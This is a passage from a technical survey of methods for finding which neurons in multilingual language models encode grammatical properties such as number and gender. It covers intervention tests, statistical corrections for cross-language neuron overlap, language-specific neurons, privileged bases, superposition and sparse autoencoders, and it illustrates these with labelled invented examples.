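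Such large shifts can make one neuron outweigh many others. In the earlier example with ten copies, shifting one copy by eight times the difference moves it from 1 to −15. The sum falls from 10 to −6, so the next layer receives a masculine signal although nine of the ten copies are still feminine. This shows that the next layer responds to the neuron, but it greatly exaggerates the neuron's role in ordinary sentences. The replacement values that De Cao and colleagues learned raise the same concern, because many are close to −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM unit's range.

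An extreme value also affects neurons that the researcher left alone, because BERT repeatedly rescales each vector to a standard spread. If 768 activations have a standard deviation of 1 and one of them becomes −15, rescaling shrinks all the others by about 12 per cent. Reporting results for several coefficients, starting at 1, would show how much of an effect depends on extreme values.

It is also a mistake to dismiss neurons because altering them has no effect. Other neurons may contain the same information, and later layers may restore it from the rest of the sentence. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell along with losses of information that later layers did not reverse. In another experiment, they blocked BERT's attention to the subject so that other positions could not take information from it. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect, but blocking it from layer 2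 to layer 8 reduced accuracy by about 40 points. An intervention at one layer can therefore miss neurons that the model normally uses.

Even the correct-lemma-wrong-value score misses some side effects. If a shift in gender turns *blanca* into *blancos*, the word counts as a success because its lemma is the same and its gender has changed, even though it has also become plural. Counting changes in number separately would show whether the neurons are specific to gender. The KL term of De Cao and colleagues covers a wider range of side effects. For interventions at every word, it reduced the average divergence from the model's original predictions from 0.208 to 0.075, while the success rate barely changed.

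### Interventions on latent-variable lists

Neither Stańczak and colleagues nor Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues report an intervention on m-BERT, so it remains an open question whether the model uses the neurons they selected.

The latent-variable method, like the Gaussian one, selects neurons greedily, so it may leave out neurons that the model uses but that duplicate information from those already selected. The Gaussian results therefore give some reason to expect that intervening on the selected neurons will have weak effects. The latent-variable method could still do better than the Gaussian ranking, because it does not assume Gaussian activations and its shared weights can lead it to select several neurons with the same information, which would help in an intervention.

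Existing methods would mostly be enough to test this. A researcher could select 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 7, where the later layers can still pass information between words, and shift their activations towards the average for the other gender. The same should be done with the Probeless list and at least 30 random lists, with every shift scaled to the same length. To test agreement as well as the word itself, the researcher could shift the neurons only at the noun and mask the adjective next to it. If *casa* keeps its form but the model now gives *blanco* a higher probability than *blanca*, the altered neurons carry gender information that the model uses to choose another word.

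## Comparing neurons across languages and stages of training

Researchers have used the latent-variable probe mainly to compare languages within one model. If m-BERT encodes grammatical number with the same neurons in Spanish and Polish, it may have learned something about number that does not depend on either language. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues looked for shared neurons across 43 languages, and Wang and colleagues tracked how the overlap changes during a model's training. Both studies count the neurons that the probe selects for both languages in a pair.

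### Counting shared neurons

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a model, a layer and a property.
2. For each language that has the property, train a probe and greedily select the top 50 neurons.
3. For each pair of languages, count the neurons that are on both lists.
4. Calculate how often two random lists would share at least that many.
5. Correct for the number of pairs tested.

If two lists of 50 neurons are drawn at random from the same 768, each neuron on the first list has a 50/768 chance of being on the second. The expected overlap is therefore 50 × 50 / 768 = 3.3 neurons. For XLM-R-large, whose layers have 1,024 neurons, it is 2.4.

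Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used a permutation test for step 4. Such a test replaces the real lists with random ones many times and records how often the overlap is at least as large as the observed one. That share is the p-value. For two random lists there is also an exact formula:

P(at least m shared) = Σ C(50, j) × C(718, 50 − j) / C(768, 50), for j from m to 50

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b neurons from a. The formula gives these probabilities:

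| Shared neurons, at least | Layer of 768 | Layer of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.0085 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.0020 |
| 9 | 0.0032 | 0.00041 |
| 10 | 0.00077 | 0.000072 |
| 11 | 0.00016 | 0.000011 |
| 12 | 0.000029 | 0.0000014 |

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

In m-BERT, an overlap of seven neurons between two languages would be significant in a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the study compared 666 pairs of languages for grammatical number, and if the lists of neurons were random, about 24 pairs would share at least seven.

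The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, t. If that test passes, it compares the next p-value with 0.05 / (t − 1), and so on. It stops at the first failure, and every remaining pair counts as not significant. With five invented pairs in a 768-neuron layer:

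| Shared neurons | p-value | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.000029 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | significant |
| 9 | 0.0032 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | significant |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | not significant, stop |
| 6 | 0.098 | – | not significant |

The simpler Bonferroni correction uses 0.010 for every pair and would have rejected the third.

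For grammatical number, the first threshold is 0.05 / 666 = 0.000075. If each property is corrected separately, two languages need 12 shared neurons to pass in m-BERT or XLM-R-base, which have 768 neurons per layer, but 10 in XLM-R-large. The thresholds loosen as pairs pass, but not enough to change these figures for the published results. Estimating such small p-values by permutation takes more than 13,000 random draws, so the exact formula is more convenient.

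### Overlap in 43 languages

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues probed m-BERT, XLM-R-base and XLM-R-large for 14 properties. On average, two languages shared about 10 of their top 50 neurons for a property (20 per cent), three times the number expected by chance in a layer of 768. The next table gives the share of language pairs with significant overlap for some of the properties.

| Property | Pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
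| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison | 10 | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Polarity | 3 | 33% | 67% | 33% |

Over all 3,196 pairs, the shares are about 14, 30 and 42 per cent. Most pairs in m-BERT therefore show no significant overlap, and number accounts for more than half of those that do. The paper highlights the high overlap for comparison, polarity and number, but the figures for polarity come from three pairs. With so few tests, eight shared neurons are enough for a significant overlap, so the shares for different properties aren't directly comparable.

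XLM-R-large shares fewer neurons between languages on average than XLM-R-base, yet more of its language pairs have significant overlap for grammatical number. This can happen partly because chance overlap is lower in a wider layer, so sharing 11 neurons is significant in XLM-R-large but not in XLM-R-base. It also depends on how overlap is distributed across pairs. For example, if half the pairs in XLM-R-base shared 18 neurons and half shared 8, while every pair in XLM-R-large shared 11, the average would fall from 13 to 11 between the two models, but the share of significant pairs would rise from 50 to 100 per cent.

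But the lower bar applies to every property, so it can't explain why gender moves the other way. Without number and part of speech, the share of significant pairs falls from about 23 per cent in XLM-R-base to 14 per cent in XLM-R-large. The larger model seems to treat the two groups of properties differently, and the study doesn't explain why.

Languages of the same genus, a close grouping such as Baltic, tend to share more neurons than unrelated ones, and languages with similar syntax mostly do too. Properties with many values, such as case, tend to have less overlap across languages, although number and person are exceptions. A language's average overlap correlates very strongly with the amount of text in that language that the model was trained on. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues think more text gives better representations, which are then more alike across languages. Another possible explanation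 is that languages with a lot of text also have larger treebanks, so their probes produce more stable lists of neurons. Cutting all the treebanks to the same size would separate the two explanations.

They also suggest that sharing is a form of compression. A model with limited capacity has to handle many languages, so it learns abstractions that it can reuse. XLM-R-base, which had more training data than m-BERT, shares more, and XLM-R-large, which has more capacity, shares less. The conjecture is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. m-BERT and XLM-R-base differ in more than the amount of data, chance alone would produce some of the drop in XLM-R-large, and number and part of speech have more significant pairs in the larger model. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a different kind of evidence for the same hypothesis. During training, some neurons come to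 respond to the same concept in several languages, though these neurons encode meanings rather than grammatical properties.

### How the ranking method changes the overlap

Antverg and Belinkov found much more overlap with Probeless, which ranks neurons by differences between means. At layer 7 of m-BERT, 70 of the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French, against 13 expected by chance. With the same model and sentences, rankings from linear weights overlapped less across languages, and Gaussian rankings hardly overlapped at all.

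Greedy selection could produce this difference by itself. Suppose m-BERT encodes number with the same 200 neurons in Spanish and French, and these neurons hold 50 distinct pieces of information, each copied in four neurons. A greedy list of 50 takes one neuron for each piece. If the choice among copies is arbitrary, the Spanish and French lists share only about 12 or 13 neurons. Probeless gives all four copies the same score, so its two lists would be the same. The latent-variable method is also greedy, so its overlaps may understate how similarly a model encodes a property in two languages.

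Probeless can err in the other direction, because neurons with large activations may rank highly in every language whatever the property.

### Stricter baselines

The permutation test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list, but some neurons may help to predict almost any property, and others almost none. If the lists were random draws from a common pool of 250 generally useful neurons, two lists would share 50 × 50 / 250 = 10 neurons on average. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues found the same average overlap, which could therefore arise without any neurons specific to a property. With a pool of 200, the average would be 12.5, enough to make a typical pair significant for number.

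A uniform pool makes above-chance overlap weak evidence for neurons that encode *number* in both languages, although it can't explain why related languages share more neurons than unrelated ones. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless lists in XLM-R overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, and usually more, for every combination of language and property, even when the lists were for different properties.

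A stricter baseline is therefore the overlap between unrelated properties. These invented counts show how it works:

| | French number | French tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish number | 18 | 11 |
| Spanish tense | 12 | 15 |

The 18 neurons shared for number are almost 15 more than expected by chance, but only six or seven more than the 11 and 12 shared between number and tense. The two properties used for such a baseline should be as independent as possible. Number and case would be a poor choice in Russian, where a single ending often marks both. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues compared lists only within a property, so correcting their overlaps this way would require new counts.

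Kryvosheieva and colleagues used both kinds of control when they looked for units that respond to syntax in seven newer models. In the first, pairs of tests for the same kind of agreement shared 23 to 69 per cent of their units on average, well above their overlap with tests outside agreement. The second control took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the selection on two halves of the data. The two resulting lists shared about 1 per cent of their units, as expected by chance. They would have matched if the method simply favoured units with large or variable activations. A study with the latent-variable probe could run the second control by shuffling the labels within each language, retraining the probe and comparing the resulting lists.

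They then compared 57 languages and found that languages with more similar syntax share more units for subject–verb agreement. This agrees with the link to language family in the probing study, although the two studies used different models and selection methods.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* gives more reason for caution. The study selected neurons by their effect on the model's choice of verb form. In a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars [verb] it", it set one neuron to the value that neuron would have had if "doctor" were "doctors", then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the plural verb. It compared the 30 most influential neurons across languages. In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, the lists overlapped significantly. But the overlap was no higher for the same sentence structure than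 for different ones, which suggests that these neurons handle agreement in general rather than in a particular construction.

In m-BERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant, even though all the languages were fairly similar to English, which should have made sharing easiest to find. This is compatible with the probing study's finding that 40 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly for number, because that study pooled parts of speech in the last layer, while this one selected neurons from all layers for their effect on verbs. The result suggests that languages can share neurons that a probe can predict number from without sharing the neurons that m-BERT uses for agreement.

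### Shared neurons and shared codes

Even a perfect overlap doesn't mean that the model encodes the property in the same way. In this invented case, both lists consist of neurons 1 and 2:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish plural | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish singular | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| French plural | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| French singular | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

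A Spanish probe adds the neurons' activations, and a French probe subtracts them. Each probe predicts grammatical number perfectly in its own language but gives no information about it in the other. The two sets of neurons overlap by 100 per cent, even though the two languages encode number in unrelated ways.

The natural test is to train a probe on the shared neurons in one language and apply it unchanged to the other. If it still predicts number well, the two languages encode number in those neurons in much the same way. A quicker check is to compare the sign of each neuron's mean difference in activation between singular and plural words. A neuron whose activation rises for plurals in Spanish and falls for plurals in French counts towards the overlap, but it would push a Spanish probe towards the wrong answer in French. Both checks would make overlap figures more informative, and neither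 needs new data.

### Overlap through training

Wang and colleagues asked whether overlap grows during training and whether it predicts cross-lingual transfer, the ability to apply training in one language to another. They probed saved copies, or checkpoints, of BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing duplicate files left six, eight and four usable checkpoints respectively. Their data covered 13 languages.

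They first examined 11 properties in the finished smallest model. Overlap was highest for number and gender, with peaks at layers 13 and 17 of 25. Averaged over layers, it was 15 per cent for tense, 8 for mood and 7 for case. Random lists from a layer of 1,024 neurons would overlap by 4.9 per cent on average, so the lists for case shared only about one more neuron than random lists would. Overlap fell sharply in the last layer for every property, so comparing only the last layers would have missed most of the sharing in BLOOM. m-BERT and XLM-R did not show this drop. BLOOM's last layer serves to predict the next word, while m-BERT's serves to reproduce the current one.

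For the checkpoints, they tracked number, gender and part of speech at layers 13 and 17. They expected overlap to rise steadily but found this only in the largest model. In the smallest model, overlap almost vanished at step 600,000, near the end of training. In the middle model, it almost vanished at step 400,000 and later recovered. The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, as the compression hypothesis predicts. Its narrower layers also raise the overlap expected by chance, which is 2.4 neurons in that model, 1.6 in the middle model and 1.2 in the largest.

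To measure transfer, they trained each checkpoint on English examples of two tasks and tested it on other languages. One task was part-of-speech tagging. The other, XNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlations between overlap and transfer were:

| | XNLI, averages | XNLI, language pairs | Tagging, averages | Tagging, language pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
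| 560 million | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The columns of averages have one point per checkpoint, so a single bad checkpoint can produce a high correlation. For example, five invented checkpoints with overlaps of 20, 20, 22, 24 and 24 per cent and transfer scores of 60, 64, 62, 60 and 64 have a correlation of zero. Adding a sixth with an overlap of 2 per cent and a score of 34 raises the correlation to 0.97.

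The two smaller BLOOM models each had a checkpoint where overlap collapsed. At that checkpoint, transfer fell to roughly the level of guessing, and performance in English got worse too. Either something had gone wrong with the whole model or, as Wang and colleagues suggest is possible, the saved file was faulty. The largest model had no collapse. Its two correlations between averages were not significant, but four data points are too few to make a significant result likely.

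The correlations over language pairs are better evidence because they are moderate and significant in all three models. But they combine data from different checkpoints, and both overlap and transfer can improve with longer training. Comparing language pairs within a single checkpoint would remove this effect, but it still would not show that shared neurons cause transfer. To test that, one would have to alter the shared neurons and see whether transfer declines more than performance in English.

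### Neurons that respond to one language

The opposite question is which neurons respond mainly to a single language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find them. Their neurons are units inside the feed-forward layers. For each unit, they compute the share of words or word pieces in language k for which its activation is above zero, pₖ. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy:

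LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ, where p′ₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

A low value means that the unit is active mostly in one or two languages. In this invented example the logarithms are to base 2:

| | Spanish | Polish | Hindi | LAPE (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Unit B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Unit C | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.73 |

Unit C has the same LAPE as unit A but is almost never active. Tang and colleagues select units with a LAPE in the lowest 1 per cent and, to exclude units like C, also require an activation probability above a threshold in at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the threshold was 0.515.

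They found about 23,000 language-specific units among that model's 2.29 million, mostly in the first and last few layers. Switching off the Chinese units cut the average rating of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random units left it at 4.18. Chinese and Japanese had about a quarter of their units in common, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, states a more general version of this point in its title.

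Script also complicates the results of Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*. They asked whether ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian, contains traces of the languages that influenced Persian. They gave it the same 1,000 sentences in eight other languages and applied LAPE to the coordinates of its layer outputs.

Japanese, which has had almost no contact with Persian, had by far the most selective neurons. Arabic, Hindi and Russian had a few, and English, French, German and Turkish had none. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese has so many because its script is unfamiliar. Script would also explain why the last four languages have none, since they all use the Latin alphabet. A neuron that responds equally to Latin letters in four languages, and to nothing else, has a LAPE of 2 bits out of a possible 3, so it would not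 count as specific to any of them.

They also replaced languages with grammatical values in the formula. Most of the neurons selective for gender were selective for the neuter. But a probe recovered no information about gender in German or Russian, the two test languages whose nouns have a neuter. If the counts pool all the languages, a neuron that responds to Russian script could appear selective for the neuter. The probe's high scores for gender in Japanese and Turkish are uninformative, because those languages have no grammatical gender.

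LAPE works less well on layer outputs than on feed-forward units, where zero naturally separates active from inactive. A coordinate that is always 2 for feminine words and 1 for masculine ones identifies gender perfectly, but it has the highest possible LAPE because it is above zero for every word. The Persian study counts selective neurons but doesn't measure their overlap between languages, so it neither supports nor refutes the overlap results.

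### How a first language shapes the neurons for a second

In *Language Models as Artificial Learners*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) controlled the languages a model learns by training small 12-layer models, each on one of 15 first languages. They added English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 training steps. They followed the method of Kryvosheieva and colleagues rather than LAPE, selecting the 5 per cent of units in each part of the network whose activations best separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences.

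Issam and colleagues then compared these English units across the 105 pairs of first languages. Unit 217 in one model has no particular relation to unit 217 in another unless both models start from the same random weights. The researchers therefore measured the overlap in untrained models with identical random seeds and controlled for it statistically.

When training included English from the start, the overlap in units used for English did not correlate significantly with the distance between the models' first languages (0.12). When English began after 16,000 steps, the correlation was −0.23, so models whose first languages were more alike used more of the same units for English. The correlation reached −0.37 with the latest start, when each English sentence followed its translation into the first language. Models trained only on English showed no significant correlation.

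These correlations are modest. The p-value for −0.23 was 0.021, about what one gets by treating the 105 pairs as independent. But the pairs come from only 15 models, so one unusual model affects 14 of them. A permutation test that shuffles the languages rather than the pairs would account for this dependence. Setting the units to zero lowered accuracy on English grammar by about 3 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for random units, so the units contribute at least a little to the models' performance.

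## Whether single coordinates are the right units

The latent-variable probe and the alternative methods all select individual coordinates of a layer's output. But a property may lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates. The number of coordinates selected then depends on the coordinate system as well as on the model, even with a better probe or search method.

### What a rotation does to a list of neurons

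Take an invented layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 is +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and neuron 2 is +1 or −1 at random. Rotating every vector by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

a = (r₁ − r₂) / √2 and b = (r₁ + r₂) / √2

| Gender | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feminine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| feminine | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| masculine | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
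| masculine | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The four rows are equally likely. Before the rotation, neuron 1 carries the full 1 bit about gender. Afterwards, a is zero half the time, equally often for both genders, so it carries only half a bit, and the same is true of b. Together they still carry the full bit, because a + b is neuron 1 times √2, so the rotation has only spread the information about gender from one neuron across two.

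The effect is much greater in a larger layer. Suppose 768 uncorrelated Gaussian neurons all have a standard deviation of 1, and only the first differs by gender, with a mean of 3 for feminine words and −3 for masculine ones. That neuron alone gives 99.9 per cent accuracy. A rotation can spread the difference evenly, so that every neuron has a mean of 0.108 for one gender and −0.108 for the other. One neuron then gives 54 per cent accuracy, 50 neurons give 78 per cent, and all 768 still give 99.9 per cent.

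A random rotation spreads the difference unevenly across neurons. By chance, the best 50 would hold about a third of the squared difference and give 96 per cent accuracy, compared with about 78 per cent for 50 random ones. Selected neurons can therefore beat random ones by a wide margin even when the coordinates are arbitrary, so the margin that Fan and colleagues found in BERT, 95 per cent against 81 with 30 neurons, doesn't establish that the model stores parts of speech in single neurons.

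A stricter baseline would apply the same random rotation to all the representations, repeat the selection and compare how fast accuracy rises as coordinates are added. If accuracy rises faster with the original neurons than with the rotated coordinates, the original coordinates are special for that property. The latent-variable studies don't report this control.

A rotation can also concentrate a property in fewer coordinates. For a property with two values, a linear probe uses only one weighted sum of the neurons. If the probe can read the property, rotating an axis to point along the probe's weights makes the property readable from that one coordinate. A property with K values needs at most K − 1 axes.

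Whether a property is concentrated or dispersed therefore depends on the coordinates. The finding that about 35 neurons capture a typical property describes m-BERT's own coordinates. Comparing Arabic with Russian in the same layer still makes sense, since both are represented in the same coordinates. Comparing m-BERT with fastText is harder to interpret, because part of the difference could come from how each model's axes are oriented.

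### Privileged bases

Single coordinates are more likely to be the right units in some bases than in others. A basis is privileged when the network's design favours it, usually because some operation acts on each coordinate separately.

In theory, layer outputs have no such basis. They form the residual stream, a running sum to which every attention and MLP block adds its result, and each block reads the sum through a matrix. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would change the coordinates but not the model's predictions.

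Trained models don't quite match the theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic investigated why individual coordinates differ from random directions. They tentatively attributed the difference to the Adam optimiser, and ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of floating-point numbers as causes.

Adam scales the step for each parameter separately. On its first step, it moves every parameter that has a non-zero gradient by the same amount, say 0.001. If the gradient points along one axis, the total movement is 0.001. If it points diagonally between two axes, both parameters move by 0.001 and the total is about 0.0014. Plain gradient descent would move equally far in both cases if the gradients had the same length.

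This is some reason to treat the coordinates of a layer's output as natural units, but I think it is a weak one. An optimiser can make coordinates statistically unusual without making any of them correspond to gender or tense.

The case for single coordinates is stronger inside an MLP layer. The layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number separately, and uses a second matrix to return to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP activations. One simple non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). Because such a rotation changes what the layer computes, training may favor lining up useful distinctions with single units.

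### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Even a privileged basis has a limited number of coordinates, and a model may need to represent more features than that. Superposition is the idea that it does so by giving features directions that are not at right angles. Three features can share two neurons in this way:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| feminine | 1 | 0 |
| plural | −0.5 | 0.87 |
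| past | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A word's score for a feature is the dot product of the word's vector and the feature's direction. A word that is only plural scores 1 for plural and −0.5 for the others. A feminine plural word has the vector (0.5, 0.87) and scores 0.5 for feminine, 0.5 for plural and −1 for past, so all three features are still readable. But a word with all three has the vector (0, 0), the same as a word with none, so superposition works only if few features are present at the same time.

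Neuron 1 responds to all three features, which makes it polysemantic. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a real neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They argue that polysemantic neurons make it hard to verify causally what Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues found with the latent-variable probe. If a neuron encodes grammatical number in two languages, altering it may also change things unrelated to number.

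### Agreement circuits in MLP units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares units directly on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Its sentences come in pairs, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which calls for "has". The metric m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

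They scored each unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the metric depends on that activation. The highest-scoring units form the circuit, and a unit counts separately at each word position. They chose circuits on 300 pairs for each of four sentence templates and tested them on another 40.

Two measures evaluate a circuit:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit only) − m(none) ] / [ m(full model) − m(none) ]

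completeness = [ m(all but the circuit) − m(none) ] / [ m(full model) − m(none) ]

"Circuit only" means that every other unit of the same kind is set to its average activation, and "none" means that all of them are. For example, if m is 5 for the full model, 1 with no units, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 with everything except the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Completeness can show that a circuit leaves out duplicate units, because they would keep producing the behaviour without the circuit.

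Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality made of MLP outputs, the vectors that the MLP layers add to the residual stream. These outputs have the same coordinates as the representations that intrinsic probing uses. With a better scoring method, about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP units at each position. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models.

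This is the best evidence here that the choice of coordinates matters for grammar. But the test leaves the attention layers running normally, so the 200 units account only for the MLP layers' part in agreement. The test sentences also follow templates, and agreement in natural text could involve more units.

Some units appear to match a grammatical category. For example, unit 4140 in layer 17 has high activations for plural nouns in several languages. Others are less consistent. Unit 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations for plural subjects in English and positive ones for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A linear probe would give this unit a single weight, which could not fit both patterns.

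### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions themselves. It approximates each vector as

r ≈ b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than coordinates, and training requires most fᵢ to be zero for any given word. The training uses no grammatical labels.

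An autoencoder's objective doesn't depend on the coordinate system, because rotating the data only rotates the directions it learns. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could represent gender as a direction both before and after the rotation, whereas the list of neurons that encode gender changes length. An autoencoder can also, in principle, separate features in superposition.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and trained linear probes for grammatical properties in up to 23 languages. For each language and property, they listed the 32 features that most influenced the probe. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent (shared features divided by all features on either list), which means about 21 of the 32 features were shared. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages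 that inflect for it. Lists for different properties overlapped by 13.9 per cent on average, a baseline of the kind that the m-BERT overlap figures lack.

Removing the features that at least two languages shared lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent. To test the model itself rather than the probes, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences while they set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. But they picked the features by hand, had to tune the values for each concept and language, and sometimes got nonsense. They also noticed that some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

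The autoencoders learned mostly from English text. They reconstructed other languages well, but a dictionary with few directions specific to Finnish may represent Finnish using directions learned from English, which would raise the overlap. Training an autoencoder on equal amounts of text in each language would test this.

Researchers have studied grammatical number in English most closely. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for features that make a model choose "are" over "is". They swapped a feature's value between matched singular and plural sentences and measured how far this moved the model's preference for singular verbs towards its preference in the other sentence. A strength of 1 means the two preferences became equal. For sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", the table gives the strongest feature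 in each model's word embeddings, the vectors a model starts from before it processes context.

| Model | Making a plural subject singular | Making a singular subject plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Almost all the number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the embeddings mark plurals. The one exception, a singular feature in Llama, appeared with only one type of sentence. They conclude that these models treat the singular as the default and mark only the plural, as linguists have proposed for human languages. Removing a plural feature also generally had a stronger effect than adding one in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama.

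Part of this asymmetry may come from the autoencoder. If a model encodes plural as +v and singular as −v, the autoencoder can represent both with one feature, either one that is active for plural nouns or one that is active for singular nouns. Singular nouns are more common in English, so the plural feature is active less often, which suits an autoencoder that has to describe each word with few features. We therefore can't tell from a shortage of singular features how the model itself encodes the singular.

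Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that a convincing intervention can point to the wrong feature. In Pythia, one feature strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value. Without this intervention, its value in "The dogs that the cat sees" would depend on the number of "cat", so the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with "dogs". Other features came in near-identical pairs, probably because the autoencoder had split one feature into two.

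### Do the features make better probes?

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts that a model uses, its features should help a probe, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 two-way classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the features by how much each one's mean activation differed between the two classes, which is the Probeless score applied to features, and trained a linear probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including plain logistic regression, that start from the model's full activation vector.

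In the main comparison, the best method for each task was chosen on validation data, once with the feature probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, the feature probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Including them did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unequal. In direct comparisons, the feature probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples.

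This removes one argument for the features, but it doesn't test whether they help locate a property, which is the goal of intrinsic probing. A probe on the full vector can already use any direction, so a new set of directions adds little. A more useful test would compare a few features with the same number of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, came closer to that comparison. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP units with the largest activations and treated each unit's positive and negative activations as separate units. On the same kind of probing tasks, these units matched or beat the transcoder's features in all eight comparisons.

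Many of the transcoder features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single MLP unit. In the later layers of Gemma models, such features accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity, depending on the model's size. These features were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 features from different random seeds, about 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single units. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred. A list of selected features therefore needs the same check for stability across seeds as a list of neurons.

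The transcoders had one clear advantage. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6 per cent of cases, while MLP units almost never were. Yet the MLP units scored 0.988 out of 1 on the probing test for these phrases. A unit can therefore predict a phrase almost perfectly without being a detector for it, so a high score from any kind of probe is not enough to identify a detector.

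MLP units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their highest activations, but they were more polysemantic over their full activation range. Linear probes use the full range, so they may suit MLP units less well than these comparisons suggest.

### Groups of units that span layers

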